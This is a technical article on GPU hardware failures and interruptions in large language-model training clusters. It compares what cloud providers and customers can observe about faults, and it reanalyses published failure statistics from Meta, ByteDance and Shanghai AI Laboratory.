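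An agent can also send its findings only to the customer. NVIDIA's open-source agent, NVSentinel, monitors more than 40,000 GPUs. *GPU Fault Detection with NVSentinel on Azure AKS* describes a trial on Azure's Kubernetes service. Part of the agent runs on every GPU node and reads DCGM's measurements and the system log. The agent stores the faults it finds in a database and updates the node's status in Kubernetes. A customer who installs it this way has the detailed fault history, while the provider can at most read the status in Kubernetes.

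### Who reports the fault and restarts the machine?

When the provider hasn't noticed a fault, the customer has to report it. On Google's GPU machines, this takes a single command. Google Cloud's *Report faulty host* lists the reasons a customer can give: poor performance, silent data corruption, an unrecoverable GPU error with an Xid, or an unspecified problem. The customer can add a description, such as the Xid message. Slurm clusters that use Google's auto-repair feature file these reports automatically.

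The virtual machine keeps running for 10 to 12 minutes while Google processes the report. Google then stops it and begins the repair, which usually takes 3 to 14 days. For A4 and A3 Ultra machines, Google tries to move the virtual machine to a healthy host. On the A4X, the virtual machine stays stopped until its own host returns to service. Google restarts the virtual machine automatically if the customer has chosen that setting. Otherwise, the customer must restart it.

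Google therefore knows exactly when it stopped and restarted the virtual machine, but those times are a poor guide to when the training job stopped. The job may have failed hours before the customer identified and reported the node. Google's records may show no restart for the healthy nodes, because the customer can restart the training program without restarting their virtual machines. If a job on 500 nodes loses one of them, Google's records could show only one restart.

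*Predicting and detecting failures* (Russinovich, 2026) describes an Azure system that predicts hardware failures, moves eligible workloads and notifies customers when they need to act. When a virtual machine becomes unavailable, Azure labels what initiated the event as the platform, the customer, the virtual machine itself or unknown, according to Microsoft's *Resource Health virtual machine Health Annotations*. Customers can also report suspected hardware problems through a preview service, and Microsoft uses the reports in its models of Azure's health. One of Microsoft's testing tools can report failed nodes automatically if the customer sets it up to.

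Reports about Azure's large computing nodes must include the name of the physical server. According to an Azure guide on SkillsMP, a directory of instructions for AI agents, Azure cannot otherwise identify the server to repair. Before rebooting or draining the node, the customer must read the name from a file that the hypervisor shares with the virtual machine. Azure may need the name, even though it placed the virtual machine on that server, because the virtual machine could have moved by the time someone reads the report.

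On AWS, the customer may have to do more of the work. An article hosted by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, gives an example of training on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, in which a customer has reserved a fixed number of machines and one GPU fails. A health monitor marks the machine as unhealthy, and EKS tries to move that machine's part of the job to another one. If no spare is available, that part waits, and the customer has to find and delete the failed job and remove the bad machine by hand. AWS describes how its support staff helped a customer build checks to run before and during training, using nvidia-smi, DCGM and Amazon's monitoring service.

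Specialist and managed services take over more of these steps. Nebius keeps spare GPUs for each customer and replaces a drained node within minutes. Google Cloud's managed training service checks nodes while a job runs and automatically replaces those that fail.

A provider can learn far more from support tickets than from any of its own instruments. For problems that affect several nodes, Google Cloud asks customers for the names of all the machines in the cluster, the nodes they suspect, complete NCCL logs and the exact command that failed. NCCL's logs normally include the number of GPUs in each group, so a provider could answer most questions about a job's size from one ticket. But it gets this information only when a customer needs help, and only for that job. Crusoe, another GPU cloud, can collect part of the material for a support ticket itself. Its software runs NVIDIA's bug-report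 script on the customer's Kubernetes node and uploads the result, according to Crusoe's *Instance Health*.

The table compares what the operator of the machines can see under each arrangement. "Documented" means at least one operator has described it, and "possible" means only that the technology allows it.

| Signal | Virtual machine | Whole server | Managed service | Owned fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
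| Xid errors | Documented: some codes at Google Cloud | Possible: agent or customer's report | Documented: Nebius, CoreWeave | Documented: Cui and colleagues |
| ECC counters | Documented: replacement limits at Google Cloud | Possible: agent or customer's report | Documented: Nebius | Documented: NVIDIA's command-line tool |
| Link errors | Documented: InfiniBand status at VESSL | Possible: network switches | Documented: Nebius | Documented: DeepSeek |
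| Job exit | Possible: support ticket, or a drop in traffic or power | Possible: support ticket, or a drop in traffic or power | Documented: Nebius, with managed Slurm | Documented: Cui and colleagues |
| Machine restart | Documented: Google Cloud | Possible: management controller | Documented: node replacement at Google Cloud | Documented: Cui and colleagues |

### Customers that run their own checks

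Some customers prefer not to depend on the provider's checks. Netflix, which uses Amazon's cloud, has built its own reliability platform for large-scale training and for running finished models. InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) describes layered health checks, automated repairs and training software that keeps jobs running despite hardware failures. This software also changes what the provider can observe, because if a job survives the loss of a node, the provider may see one machine fail or leave service while the others keep working.

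Modal, which runs customers' programs on GPUs, rents more than 20,000 GPUs at a time from AWS, Google, Azure and Oracle. NVIDIA's most thorough DCGM test takes about an hour, and even the shortest takes at least a minute, which is too long for customers who want a machine immediately. Modal (2025) therefore runs only light checks when a machine starts, including a read and write on one randomly chosen GPU. It reasons that the cloud provider has probably tested the hardware already.

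Modal is a customer of the large clouds and a provider to its own users. fal, a service for running AI models, is in a similar position. According to its *GPU Health*, fal drains faulty nodes, resets GPUs and runs stress tests itself, but asks the data centres to replace broken GPUs. With an intermediary like Modal or fal, the hardware's owner may know only the intermediary's name, while the intermediary has the driver's logs and knows whose program was running.

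## What interrupted Meta's training runs, from Llama 3 to Prometheus?

Meta trains its language models on its own clusters, so its engineers can work out why most interruptions happened. They have published figures for Llama 3 (2024), for a job on about 32,000 GPUs (February 2026) and for Prometheus, a cluster with hundreds of thousands of GPUs (October 2026). The hardware and the causes of interruptions changed over that time. Meta's engineers also changed the names they use for the causes, which may explain some of the apparent changes.

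### Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs

Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. It had planned 47 of them, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists the other 419 by cause. The table below gives Meta's counts and recalculated percentages.

| Cause | Meta's category | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory (HBM3) | GPU | 72 | 17.2% |
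| Software bug | Dependency | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | Network | 35 | 8.4% |
| Host maintenance | Unplanned maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | GPU | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | GPU | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network adapter | Host | 7 | 1.7% |
| NCCL watchdog timeout | Unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
| Silent data corruption | GPU | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU thermal interface or sensor | GPU | 6 | 1.4% |
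| SSD | Host | 3 | 0.7% |
| Power supply | Host | 3 | 0.7% |
| Chassis, expansion board, CPU, system memory (2 each) | Host | 8 | 1.9% |
| Other software dependency | Dependency | 2 | 0.5% |

Meta printed 30.1 percent for faulty GPUs, where the count gives 35.3 percent. The mistake carries over into its total for all GPU problems. The six GPU rows make up

(148 + 72 + 19 + 17 + 6 + 6) / 419 = 268 / 419 = 64.0%

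but Meta gives 58.7 percent, which is the sum of the six printed percentages. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* repeats both wrong figures. Its headline is right all the same, since the top two rows make up 52.5 percent.

Meta also attributes about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, but it is unclear which rows this includes. Meta may have counted everything except software and the network, which comes to 328 interruptions, or 78.3 percent. That grouping would leave out broken switches and cables, which are hardware, and include watchdog timeouts, whose cause Meta lists as unknown. Including the switches and cables and excluding the timeouts gives 85 percent.

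Meta's later figures for the hardware share of Llama 3 interruptions are lower. Meta (2025) puts it at over 66 percent, in a sentence about GPU memory, processing grids and network switches. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, a conference talk by Meta engineers, put it at more than 70 percent. Their figure would fit if they divided the same 328 interruptions by all 466, including planned ones. These figures could all be correct, but a percentage for "hardware" is hard to interpret without a list of the causes it includes.

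The distinction between planned and unexpected interruptions is also unclear. Meta says automated maintenance interrupted training at least once a day, which would make at least 54 interruptions in 54 days, but it counted only 47 planned interruptions of all kinds. It probably counted some maintenance as unexpected, since 32 of the unexpected interruptions are labeled "host maintenance".

Software handled nearly all of these stops, and Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. One of their main tools was PyTorch's flight recorder, which recorded each collective operation and saved the record when a timeout occurred. NVLink faults were harder to diagnose. A GPU reads and writes another GPU's memory over NVLink almost as if it were its own, so when the link or the other GPU failed, the operation often stalled without a clear error code. Meta's communication library detected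 such stalls and ended them with a timeout. An engineer naming the cause later could reasonably have chosen either "faulty GPU" or "watchdog timeout".

### The job on 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues report the failures of a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The model had 2 trillion parameters and was probably Llama 4 Behemoth, which Quirk and colleagues say Meta scaled to 32,000 H100s. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about nine a day overall, or one every 2.6 hours. Llama 3's training was interrupted about as often on half as many GPUs.

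Their list contains 678 interruptions, which would take about 74 days to accumulate at that rate. The list may include some planned stops, because they call the interruptions unexpected in one place but describe the list as complete in another.

| Cause | Names hardware? | Interruptions | Share of 678 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory (HBM3) | Yes | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe device | Yes | 122 | 18.0% |
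| NCCL watchdog timeout | No | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU compute | Yes | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bug | No | 48 | 7.1% |
| Host maintenance | No | 42 | 6.2% |
| Kernel fault | No | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboot | No | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical error or silent data corruption | No | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switch or cable | Yes | 36 | 5.3% |
| SSD | Yes | 30 | 4.4% |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | Yes | 8 | 1.2% |
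| Unknown | No | 7 | 1.0% |
| System memory | Yes | 2 | 0.3% |
| System cooling | Yes | 2 | 0.3% |
| GPU thermal interface or sensor | Yes | 1 | 0.1% |

Faulty GPU compute used to be the most common cause of interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues credit its decline to work on specific failure modes and to "aggressive isolation", which means taking suspect GPUs out of service early. They say memory problems then became the most common cause. PCIe faults, negligible in the previous version of the job, came second. In some of these cases, GPUs reported uncorrectable errors or an unusual number of corrected ones. The team also traced a growing number of SSD failures to a firmware bug that left the drives read-only.

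Kernel faults are crashes or lockups of the operating system. They were usually brief, and rebooting the server fixed them. Salpekar and colleagues suspect that a mixture of hardware defects, software bugs and unusual workloads caused them, so a kernel fault could count as either a hardware or a software fault.

The reported hardware share is 78 percent, the same as for Llama 3. The rows for specific pieces of hardware, from GPU memory to cooling, add up to only 406 interruptions, or 60 percent. Adding numerical errors and host maintenance brings the share to 72 percent. Reaching 78 percent requires also counting some of the kernel faults, reboots, timeouts or unknown causes. In Llama 3's table, the rows for specific pieces of hardware make up 76 percent. The two lists therefore differ more than their matching totals suggest, though the difference may lie in how confidently engineers named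 the cause.

### Which causes became rarer?

Rates show change better than shares do, because when one cause becomes rarer, the shares of all the others go up. Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs filled 2,048 servers, which makes 110,592 server-days over the 54 days. Dividing each count by that number and multiplying by 1,000 gives a rate per 1,000 server-days, the unit Salpekar and colleagues use. If the job sometimes ran on fewer GPUs, its true rates were a little higher. For the later job, each cause's rate is its share multiplied by the overall rate of 2.3.

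| Cause | Llama 3, per 1,000 servers a day | 32,000-GPU job, per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, or faulty GPU compute | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| GPU main memory | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| PCIe device | – | 0.41 |
| Software bug | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Network switch or cable | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Host maintenance | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| NCCL watchdog timeout | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Silent data corruption or numerical error | 0.05 | 0.13 |
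| Kernel fault or reboot | – | 0.26 |
| All unexpected interruptions | 3.8 | 2.3 |

GPU memory caused interruptions at a slightly lower rate than before, but it became the most common cause because faulty GPUs had become much rarer.

Relabelling could account for part of the eightfold fall in the rate of faulty GPUs, from 1.34 to 0.17. Llama 3's label, "faulty GPU", is broader than the later job's "faulty GPU compute". Llama 3's table also has no row for PCIe devices, so a GPU that dropped off the bus in 2024 may well have counted as faulty. If every PCIe fault in the later job would have counted as "faulty GPU" in the earlier one, the rate fell from 1.34 to 0.58, which is still a large improvement. If all the timeouts, kernel faults and reboots in both jobs were also GPU faults, which is an extreme assumption, the rate still fell by a quarter, from 1.40 to 1.05.

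Timeouts more than tripled, and this is the change most likely to come from labelling. A timeout is a symptom, and an interruption keeps that label unless someone investigates long enough to find the cause. A team with good automation may replace the suspect server instead. The increase in numerical errors is also doubtful, because Meta's category for Llama 3 was silent data corruption, while the later one also includes numerical errors that are easy to notice, such as a calculation that ends in "not a number".

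The software category has similar problems. If Meta's engineers counted operating-system crashes as software bugs in 2024, the comparable fall is from 0.49 to 0.29, not 0.16 (or to 0.42, if the reboots belong there too). The network figures are probably the most comparable, because the row has the same name in both lists and a broken cable is hard to mistake for anything else, though engineers could still have filed a timeout caused by a bad connection in the wrong row.

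### Seven bad servers

The 37 numerical failures took up a lot of the engineers' time because they often needed manual investigation, whereas automation could detect and remove a server with a dead SSD. Seven of the roughly 4,000 servers caused these failures, averaging about five each, presumably because the job kept using them after it restarted.

The model Salpekar and colleagues describe, possibly Behemoth, divides parts of each layer into "experts" and uses only some of them for any piece of text. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion, all in one expert of one layer, suddenly jumped to values above ten million. The engineers knew which server held which part of the model, so they could trace the damaged parameters to the server and confirm the fault with diagnostic tools.

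That method depends on visible damage in one place. For less obvious cases, Meta built a test that does a fully repeatable training run on a single server. Training normally gives slightly different results each time, partly because the software chooses among several fast methods for the same calculation. The test turns off those choices and feeds in the same data in the same order, so every healthy server should produce exactly the same checkpoint after a given number of steps. A server that produces a different checkpoint is suspect. If a server makes errors only occasionally, the test may need many runs to detect it.

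For ordinary hangs, Meta had a much faster tool, which collects a record of communications from all the GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. If the job hangs, the tool first identifies which collective operation is blocking the others, then which GPUs failed to join that operation or stopped partway. The analysis takes under five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs. Engineers tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in jobs of several hundred GPUs each. It identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases and included it on a short list of suspects in the rest. These hangs had known causes and occurred in fairly small jobs, so the result may not fully apply to real faults in the large job.

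The tool also helps when a job slows down without stopping. It adds up the time each GPU spends in collective operations. The GPU with the lowest total is usually the one causing the slowdown, because it reaches the operations last and doesn't have to wait for the others.

Faster diagnosis may partly explain why the later job achieved 95 to 97 percent effective training time, compared with more than 90 percent for Llama 3. The two jobs stopped about equally often. If interruptions account for all the lost time, the later job lost 5 to 8 minutes per interruption and Llama 3 lost up to 17.

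### Prometheus

Prometheus is a cluster in New Albany, Ohio, that spans several buildings. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimated in October 2026 that the cluster had the computing power of 536,000 H100s. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta trained its Muse Wonder models there, with an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000.

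Converted to the previous table's unit, with 8,000 GPUs counted as 1,000 servers, those figures are about 4.1 and 3.6 interruptions a day. Llama 3 had 4.2, including planned stops, and the 32,000-GPU job had 2.3. Per GPU-hour, Prometheus was therefore about as reliable as Llama 3's cluster and clearly less reliable than the cluster that ran the 32,000-GPU job.

The new hardware probably explains much of this. NVLink joins eight GPUs in an H100 server but 72 on Prometheus, in what Meta calls a domain. In the version with NVIDIA's GB200 chips, each domain spans two racks. The links are longer, and there are many more of them. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian report based on an article in The Register, reports over 600,000 links and says even a small loss of signal quality forced links to reconnect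 repeatedly. Meta responded by monitoring the links continuously and stress-testing the systems before using them. ServerNews gives no counts by cause, so these link faults can't be compared with the PCIe or memory faults of the earlier job.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Prometheus. Its GPUs do far more computing per hour than an H100, so Meta gets more training done in the same number of GPU-hours between interruptions. Lee and colleagues' average also covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores, whereas Llama 3's 54 days were all pretraining.

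An interruption may not mean the same thing on Prometheus either. On Llama 3's cluster, one broken GPU could force the whole job to restart. ServerNews reports that a fault on Prometheus stays within one replica while the others go on training, as in the recovery system Meta built for 100,000 GPUs. It also describes an interruption as almost any fault that sends the process back to its last checkpoint. If Meta counts single-replica restarts, many of the interruptions on Prometheus disrupted training much less than those in the Llama 3 table.

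### Did interruptions really fall by 99 percent?

According to ServerNews, the first phase of Prometheus began with about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, and within a year Meta had cut this by 99 percent, to about 11. At the initial rate, a job on 8,000 GPUs would stop about every 86 seconds, too often to train a large model, so the early figure most likely comes from a new installation that Meta was still getting to work properly. The 99 percent reduction is relative to that early figure, so it does not show that Prometheus is a hundred times more reliable than Meta's older clusters. Even 11 a day for every 8,000 GPUs is nearly five times the rate of the 32,000-GPU job.

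Eleven interruptions a day for 8,000 GPUs is also hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' figures. It works out at about 17,500 GPU-hours between interruptions, while theirs give 47,000. The 11 might date from before the Muse Wonder runs or include other jobs on the cluster, or The Register or ServerNews might have misread it. The unit seems to be right, because it makes Meta's two targets nearly equal. Two interruptions a day for 8,000 GPUs is one per 96,000 GPU-hours, and the other target is one per 100,000. Lee and colleagues' numbers are the better ones to use because they come directly from Meta and are for named training runs.

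### Eight spares in every 72

ServerNews also reports that only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each domain work at any one time. The other eight are hot spares, ready to take over. In the GB200 systems a domain fills two racks, so accounts that give eight spares per rack are not quite right. Across the cluster, about 11,000 of every 100,000 installed GPUs are spares.

Quirk and colleagues' talk supports the report. They don't mention Prometheus, but in their model of a Meta cluster with 1,024 domains of 72 GPUs each, the best arrangement is 64 working GPUs and 8 spares in each domain.

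Spares have to be in the right place to be useful. Tensor parallelism must stay within a domain, so if a job uses all 72 GPUs and one breaks, a healthy GPU elsewhere can't fill the gap. The job needs a whole new domain. In the model, each domain has 36 trays with two GPUs apiece, a tray fails on average every 20,000 hours, and a repair takes 24 hours. At any moment the share of domains with a broken tray is then roughly

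36 × 24 / 20,000 = 4.3%

Failures sometimes bunch together, and a whole domain can fail at once, so the model doubles the reserve to 8.6 percent of all domains. If each domain has eight spare GPUs of its own, it can lose up to four trays and keep running, and Meta needs to reserve only 1.4 percent of its domains.

Counting the spares inside the domains, about 12 percent of all GPUs are now idle instead of 8.6 percent. The share of the cluster's GPU time that goes into useful training is slightly lower with the spares, at 68.5 percent against 68.8. The cluster still gets about 2 percent more done, because idle GPUs use little power and the working ones can use the rest to run 3.4 percent faster. A shorter repair time or sturdier trays could reverse the result, and Quirk and colleagues stress that no single arrangement is always best.

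Their assumptions about hardware look realistic. Including failures of whole domains, which they put at one per 10,000 hours, the assumptions imply a failure about every 38,000 GPU-hours, not far from the 47,000 that Meta later measured on Prometheus.

With hot spares, a training job still stops when a GPU fails, but it recovers sooner. ServerNews explains this, yet it lists hot spares among the ways Meta reduced the number of interruptions. Taking a server offline before it fails prevents an interruption. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* describes a Meta system called "server karma" that predicts which servers are about to have errors, so that Meta can take them offline first. A fault caught this way might appear in a list of causes as host maintenance, or not at all.

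Lee and colleagues report a "goodput" of more than 85 percent for Muse Wonder's pretraining and more than 90 percent for its reinforcement learning. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 95 to 97 percent effective training time of the 32,000-GPU job. Goodput also falls when a faulty server slows the job, whereas effective training time counts only whether the job is making progress. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues probably leave the spares out of the calculation. If one GPU in nine always stands idle, goodput for the whole cluster could not exceed 89 percent, which is less than they report for reinforcement learning.

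## What do the records of ByteDance and Shanghai AI Laboratory show?

Each of Meta's tables covers a single very large job, and Meta's engineers tried to identify the cause of every stop. ByteDance has also published records of large jobs, and it has counted the incidents in hundreds of thousands of jobs of every size. Few of those incidents have a label that indicates a broken GPU. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, recorded both how many jobs failed and how much GPU time those jobs had used, which helps explain why the counts differ so much.

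### More than 100 restarts on 10,000 GPUs

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the system ByteDance used to train its language models in 2023. In a speed test on 12,288 GPUs, the system trained a 175-billion-parameter model about 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used open-source system. The paper's failure figures come from a separate production run, which trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 10,000 GPUs over several weeks and restarted more than 100 times.

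MegaScale runs a small program on each node that regularly sends a heartbeat to a central controller. The heartbeat includes the state of the training processes, their log output and the node's network traffic. The controller searches the log output for error messages. The traffic data helps detect hangs that produce no error, because all training steps are alike and traffic should follow the same pattern in each. The controller alerts an engineer if traffic drops or fluctuates unusually, and starts the recovery itself if traffic stops or a heartbeat is late.

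The controller suspends the job on every node. Each node then tests the connections between its own network adapters, memory and GPUs, runs a data exchange among its GPUs, and then runs an all-reduce with its neighbours on the same switch. The controller blocks any node that fails, requests a healthy replacement and restarts the job from the latest checkpoint. Detection and testing took less than ten minutes on average, and the job could return to the point where it was interrupted within 15 minutes of restarting.

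MegaScale handled over 90 percent of the faults in this run automatically. Engineers handled the rest, such as GPUs that froze only occasionally during communication and so could pass the tests. They found these GPUs by looking for missing log entries. Nodes waiting for a frozen GPU logged what they had been doing when they timed out, while the node with the frozen GPU logged nothing.

Some interruptions depended on the timeout setting in NCCL. Network connections occasionally went down for a few seconds, and under the default setting NCCL timed out before they came back. A longer timeout kept the job running. Two operators with equally unreliable connections could therefore report quite different numbers of interruptions.

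These figures are too imprecise to calculate a failure rate. Jiang and colleagues don't give the exact number of GPUs or days, and it is unclear whether the 100 restarts include deliberate ones.

### Finding the machine that differs from the others

MegaScale tests machines after suspending a job. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a ByteDance system that looks for the faulty machine while the job is still running. The system relies on the machines in a large training job doing nearly the same work at the same time, so their measurements should rise and fall together. Minder compares each machine only with others in the same job, because a GPU temperature that is normal in one job may be a warning sign in another.

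Every few minutes, Minder collects the last 15 minutes of measurements, taken once a second. They include CPU use, GPU activity, NVLink traffic and the pause messages that a network adapter sends when its buffer is full. For each kind of measurement, a small neural network filters out noise and condenses each machine's recent values into a short list of numbers, zᵢ for machine i. Minder then adds up that machine's distances from all the others:

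Dᵢ = ‖zᵢ − z₁‖ + ‖zᵢ − z₂‖ + … + ‖zᵢ − zₙ‖

Minder treats the machine with the largest total as a suspect if that total is far enough above the rest. It raises an alarm only if the same machine remains the suspect for about four minutes, which filters out brief fluctuations. Minder examines one kind of measurement at a time, starting with the most informative, and stops when it finds a faulty machine.

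The method works because a fault usually changes one machine's behaviour before the job stops. When a process dies on the faulty machine, that machine's CPU use falls, while the healthy machines keep their processes running until a timeout. In one case, a degraded PCIe link on one machine slowed a 128-machine job for the 40 minutes it took several teams of engineers to find the fault by hand. Network throughput fell on all the machines, but only the faulty one began sending large numbers of pause messages.

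Deng and colleagues assembled 150 faults from nine months of training, used the first three months to train the neural networks, and tested Minder on the rest. Its precision was 0.904, so about one alarm in ten was wrong. Its recall was 0.883, so it missed the fault or picked the wrong machine in about 12 percent of cases. The test included only faults for which engineers could later confirm the faulty machine, so Minder may do worse on faults that leave less evidence.

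Minder's reported reaction time of 3.6 seconds is the time taken by one analysis. If Minder runs every eight minutes and requires four minutes of unusual behaviour, an alarm should come between 4 and 12 minutes after the fault begins. That is still faster than manual diagnosis, which took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

In seven months of ByteDance's records from 2023, ECC errors made up 38.9 percent of faults. Failed GPU programs made up 14.6 percent, GPU execution errors such as page faults 7.7 percent, and slow PCIe links 6.6 percent. Hardware faults inside the machines made up 55.8 percent.

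Lablup compared these shares with those from its own cluster of 504 newer GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. Five were NVLink errors and two were ECC errors. Lablup attributes the difference to monitoring methods, record length and job size. It relies mainly on Xid errors, which leave out slow PCIe links and lost network adapters, but this omission can't explain why NVLink errors outnumber ECC errors. Counting only ECC errors, NVLink errors and lost GPUs, ECC errors make up 91 percent of Minder's list but two of nine failures in Lablup's. The newer generation of NVLink may be part of the reason, though nine failures are too few to show it.

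### ByteDance's count of 55,365 incidents

ByteRobust, a later ByteDance system, covers far more than hardware. Wan and colleagues used it to record 55,365 incidents across 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months, so at most one job in 14 had an incident. The table uses their categories, but combines two storage categories and rewords some labels. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, and a CUDA error can mean almost any failed operation on a GPU.

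| Incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| CPU overload | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| Out of CPU memory | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Insufficient disk space | 2,755 | 5.0% |
| Shared storage or file-system error | 2,280 | 4.1% |
| InfiniBand error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Container error | 781 | 1.4% |
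| Drop in training speed | 442 | 0.8% |
| Operating-system crash | 203 | 0.4% |
| GPU memory error | 188 | 0.3% |
| "Not a number" in the results | 148 | 0.3% |
| Failure of an outside service | 128 | 0.2% |
| Lost or unreachable GPU | 76 | 0.1% |
| Faulty disk | 47 | 0.1% |

Only 264 incidents, or 0.5 percent, have a label that points directly to a faulty GPU. CPU overload and shortages of memory and disk space make up 26 percent, and probably come more often from a program's demands than from broken parts.

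Most of the labels describe symptoms, but Wan and colleagues also traced the causes behind three of them, using a month of jobs that each ran on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from user code, for example a GPU program that mishandled texts of different lengths. The other 21 came from infrastructure, such as faulty GPU memory. Infrastructure also caused 21 of the 26 job hangs and three of the four cases in which a calculation ended in "not a number". The users were ByteDance's own model engineers. On a rented cluster, they would be the customer's engineers.

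### How ByteRobust restarts a job

ByteRobust is designed to restart a failed job before anyone knows exactly what went wrong. It checks each machine every few seconds, and when a check clearly identifies a broken part, ByteRobust replaces the machine and restarts the job. For less clear failures, it stops the job and runs tests. If every machine passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job on the same machines. If the job fails again, ByteRobust goes back to an earlier version of the code.

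Wan and colleagues report how often these steps worked in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. Replacing a machine flagged by the continuous checks resolved 33 percent of failures, retrying resolved 23 percent, and restoring older code resolved 9 percent.

ByteRobust's last resort, which resolved about 1 percent, is to rerun a smaller version of the job on separate groups of machines, then repeat the test with different groups. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, it might first test groups of four neighbours and find an error among machines 12, 13, 14 and 15. It then groups the machines by their remainder after division by six and finds an error among machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. This procedure can expose silent data corruption. NVIDIA's standard diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of such corruption at ByteDance.

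When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares stack traces, which list the functions each process is executing. Most healthy processes are at the same point, so it looks for those that differ and replaces the whole group of machines they belong to. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, this can mean replacing eight machines when only one or two are faulty, so the number of machines removed is a poor measure of how many broke.

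Replacement is quick because ByteRobust keeps standby machines ready, with their software installed and their tests complete. The number depends on how many machines could fail at about the same time. If each of n machines has a probability p of failing on a given day, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k machines from n. ByteRobust keeps enough standbys to cover 99 percent of cases. In tests, that meant two for jobs on 128 or 256 machines, three for 512 and four for 1,024. If the same p applies to all four sizes, these numbers imply a daily failure rate of about 0.12 percent per machine. With standbys, the job restarted almost 11 times as fast as when the scheduler put the whole job back in the queue.

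When engineers change the code, ByteRobust updates it in place and keeps the same machines and software environment. On 16,384 GPUs this took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for requeueing the job. ByteRobust stops the job immediately for urgent fixes and applies other changes at the next failure, or after 24 hours by default if nothing fails.

ByteRobust achieved an effective training time of up to 97 percent in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. At that level, the job would have lost about 65 hours in 90 days. The 97 percent figure is at the top of the range that Meta reported for its job on 32,000 GPUs.

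### Failed jobs and GPU time in Shanghai

Hardware's share of failures also depends on whether one counts failed jobs or the GPU time they used. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) covers two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 4,704 A100 GPUs in total, from March to August 2023. Infrastructure caused 281 of the 2,575 failures in the paper's table, or 11 percent, but the jobs affected accounted for more than 82 percent of the GPU time used by all failed jobs.

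Most of the others failed almost immediately. The most common problem was a type error, a programming mistake in which code receives the wrong kind of data. It ended 620 jobs after an average of less than a minute, and together those jobs used 0.06 percent of the GPU time. ECC errors ended only 12 jobs, or 0.5 percent. Those jobs ran on an average of 680 GPUs for about 22 hours before failing and used 11 percent of the GPU time.

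Hu and colleagues calculate GPU time as the number of GPUs multiplied by the time from a job's start to its failure, so these percentages include work already saved in checkpoints as well as work lost. A job that fails after 22 hours and resumes from a recent checkpoint may lose only minutes of work, but the calculation includes all 22 hours.

The infrastructure category also covers more than hardware faults. Connection errors made up 147 of its 281 cases, and at least half of these errors occurred in jobs that used one GPU or none. Many of the errors came from outside services that the training software used for logging and monitoring.

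Failure rates also depended on the workload and the weather. Some of the smaller models kept the GPUs so busy that the server room warmed by about 5°C, and the overheated GPUs produced NVLink and ECC errors. Most of these jobs ran in July 2023, the hottest month on record at the time. These failures became much less frequent after the laboratory improved its cooling.

### Why does GPU memory rank first in one table and near last in another?

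The records put the share of GPU memory faults anywhere from 0.3 to 38.9 percent.

| Record | What the share measures | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Minder | Faults over seven months | 38.9% |
| ByteDance, Minder's test set | 150 faults with a confirmed machine | 25.7% |
| Cluster of 504 B200 GPUs | 17 failures | 11.8% |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | GPU time of failed jobs | 11.0% |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Failed jobs | 0.5% |
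| ByteDance, ByteRobust | All incidents in 778,135 jobs | 0.3% |

Minder's table lists mainly causes, while ByteRobust's lists what engineers or software saw when the job failed. If a memory fault crashes a GPU program, the training software may report only a CUDA error. If faulty memory caused 5 percent of ByteRobust's CUDA errors, that would be about 1,000 cases, more than five times the number in its row for GPU memory errors.

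That row's name is somewhat confusing, because Wan and colleagues also describe illegal memory access as a kind of GPU memory error. The row probably refers to faults that the hardware reports. ByteRobust resolved the incidents in it in about ten seconds, which would be surprisingly fast if many of them were programming mistakes.

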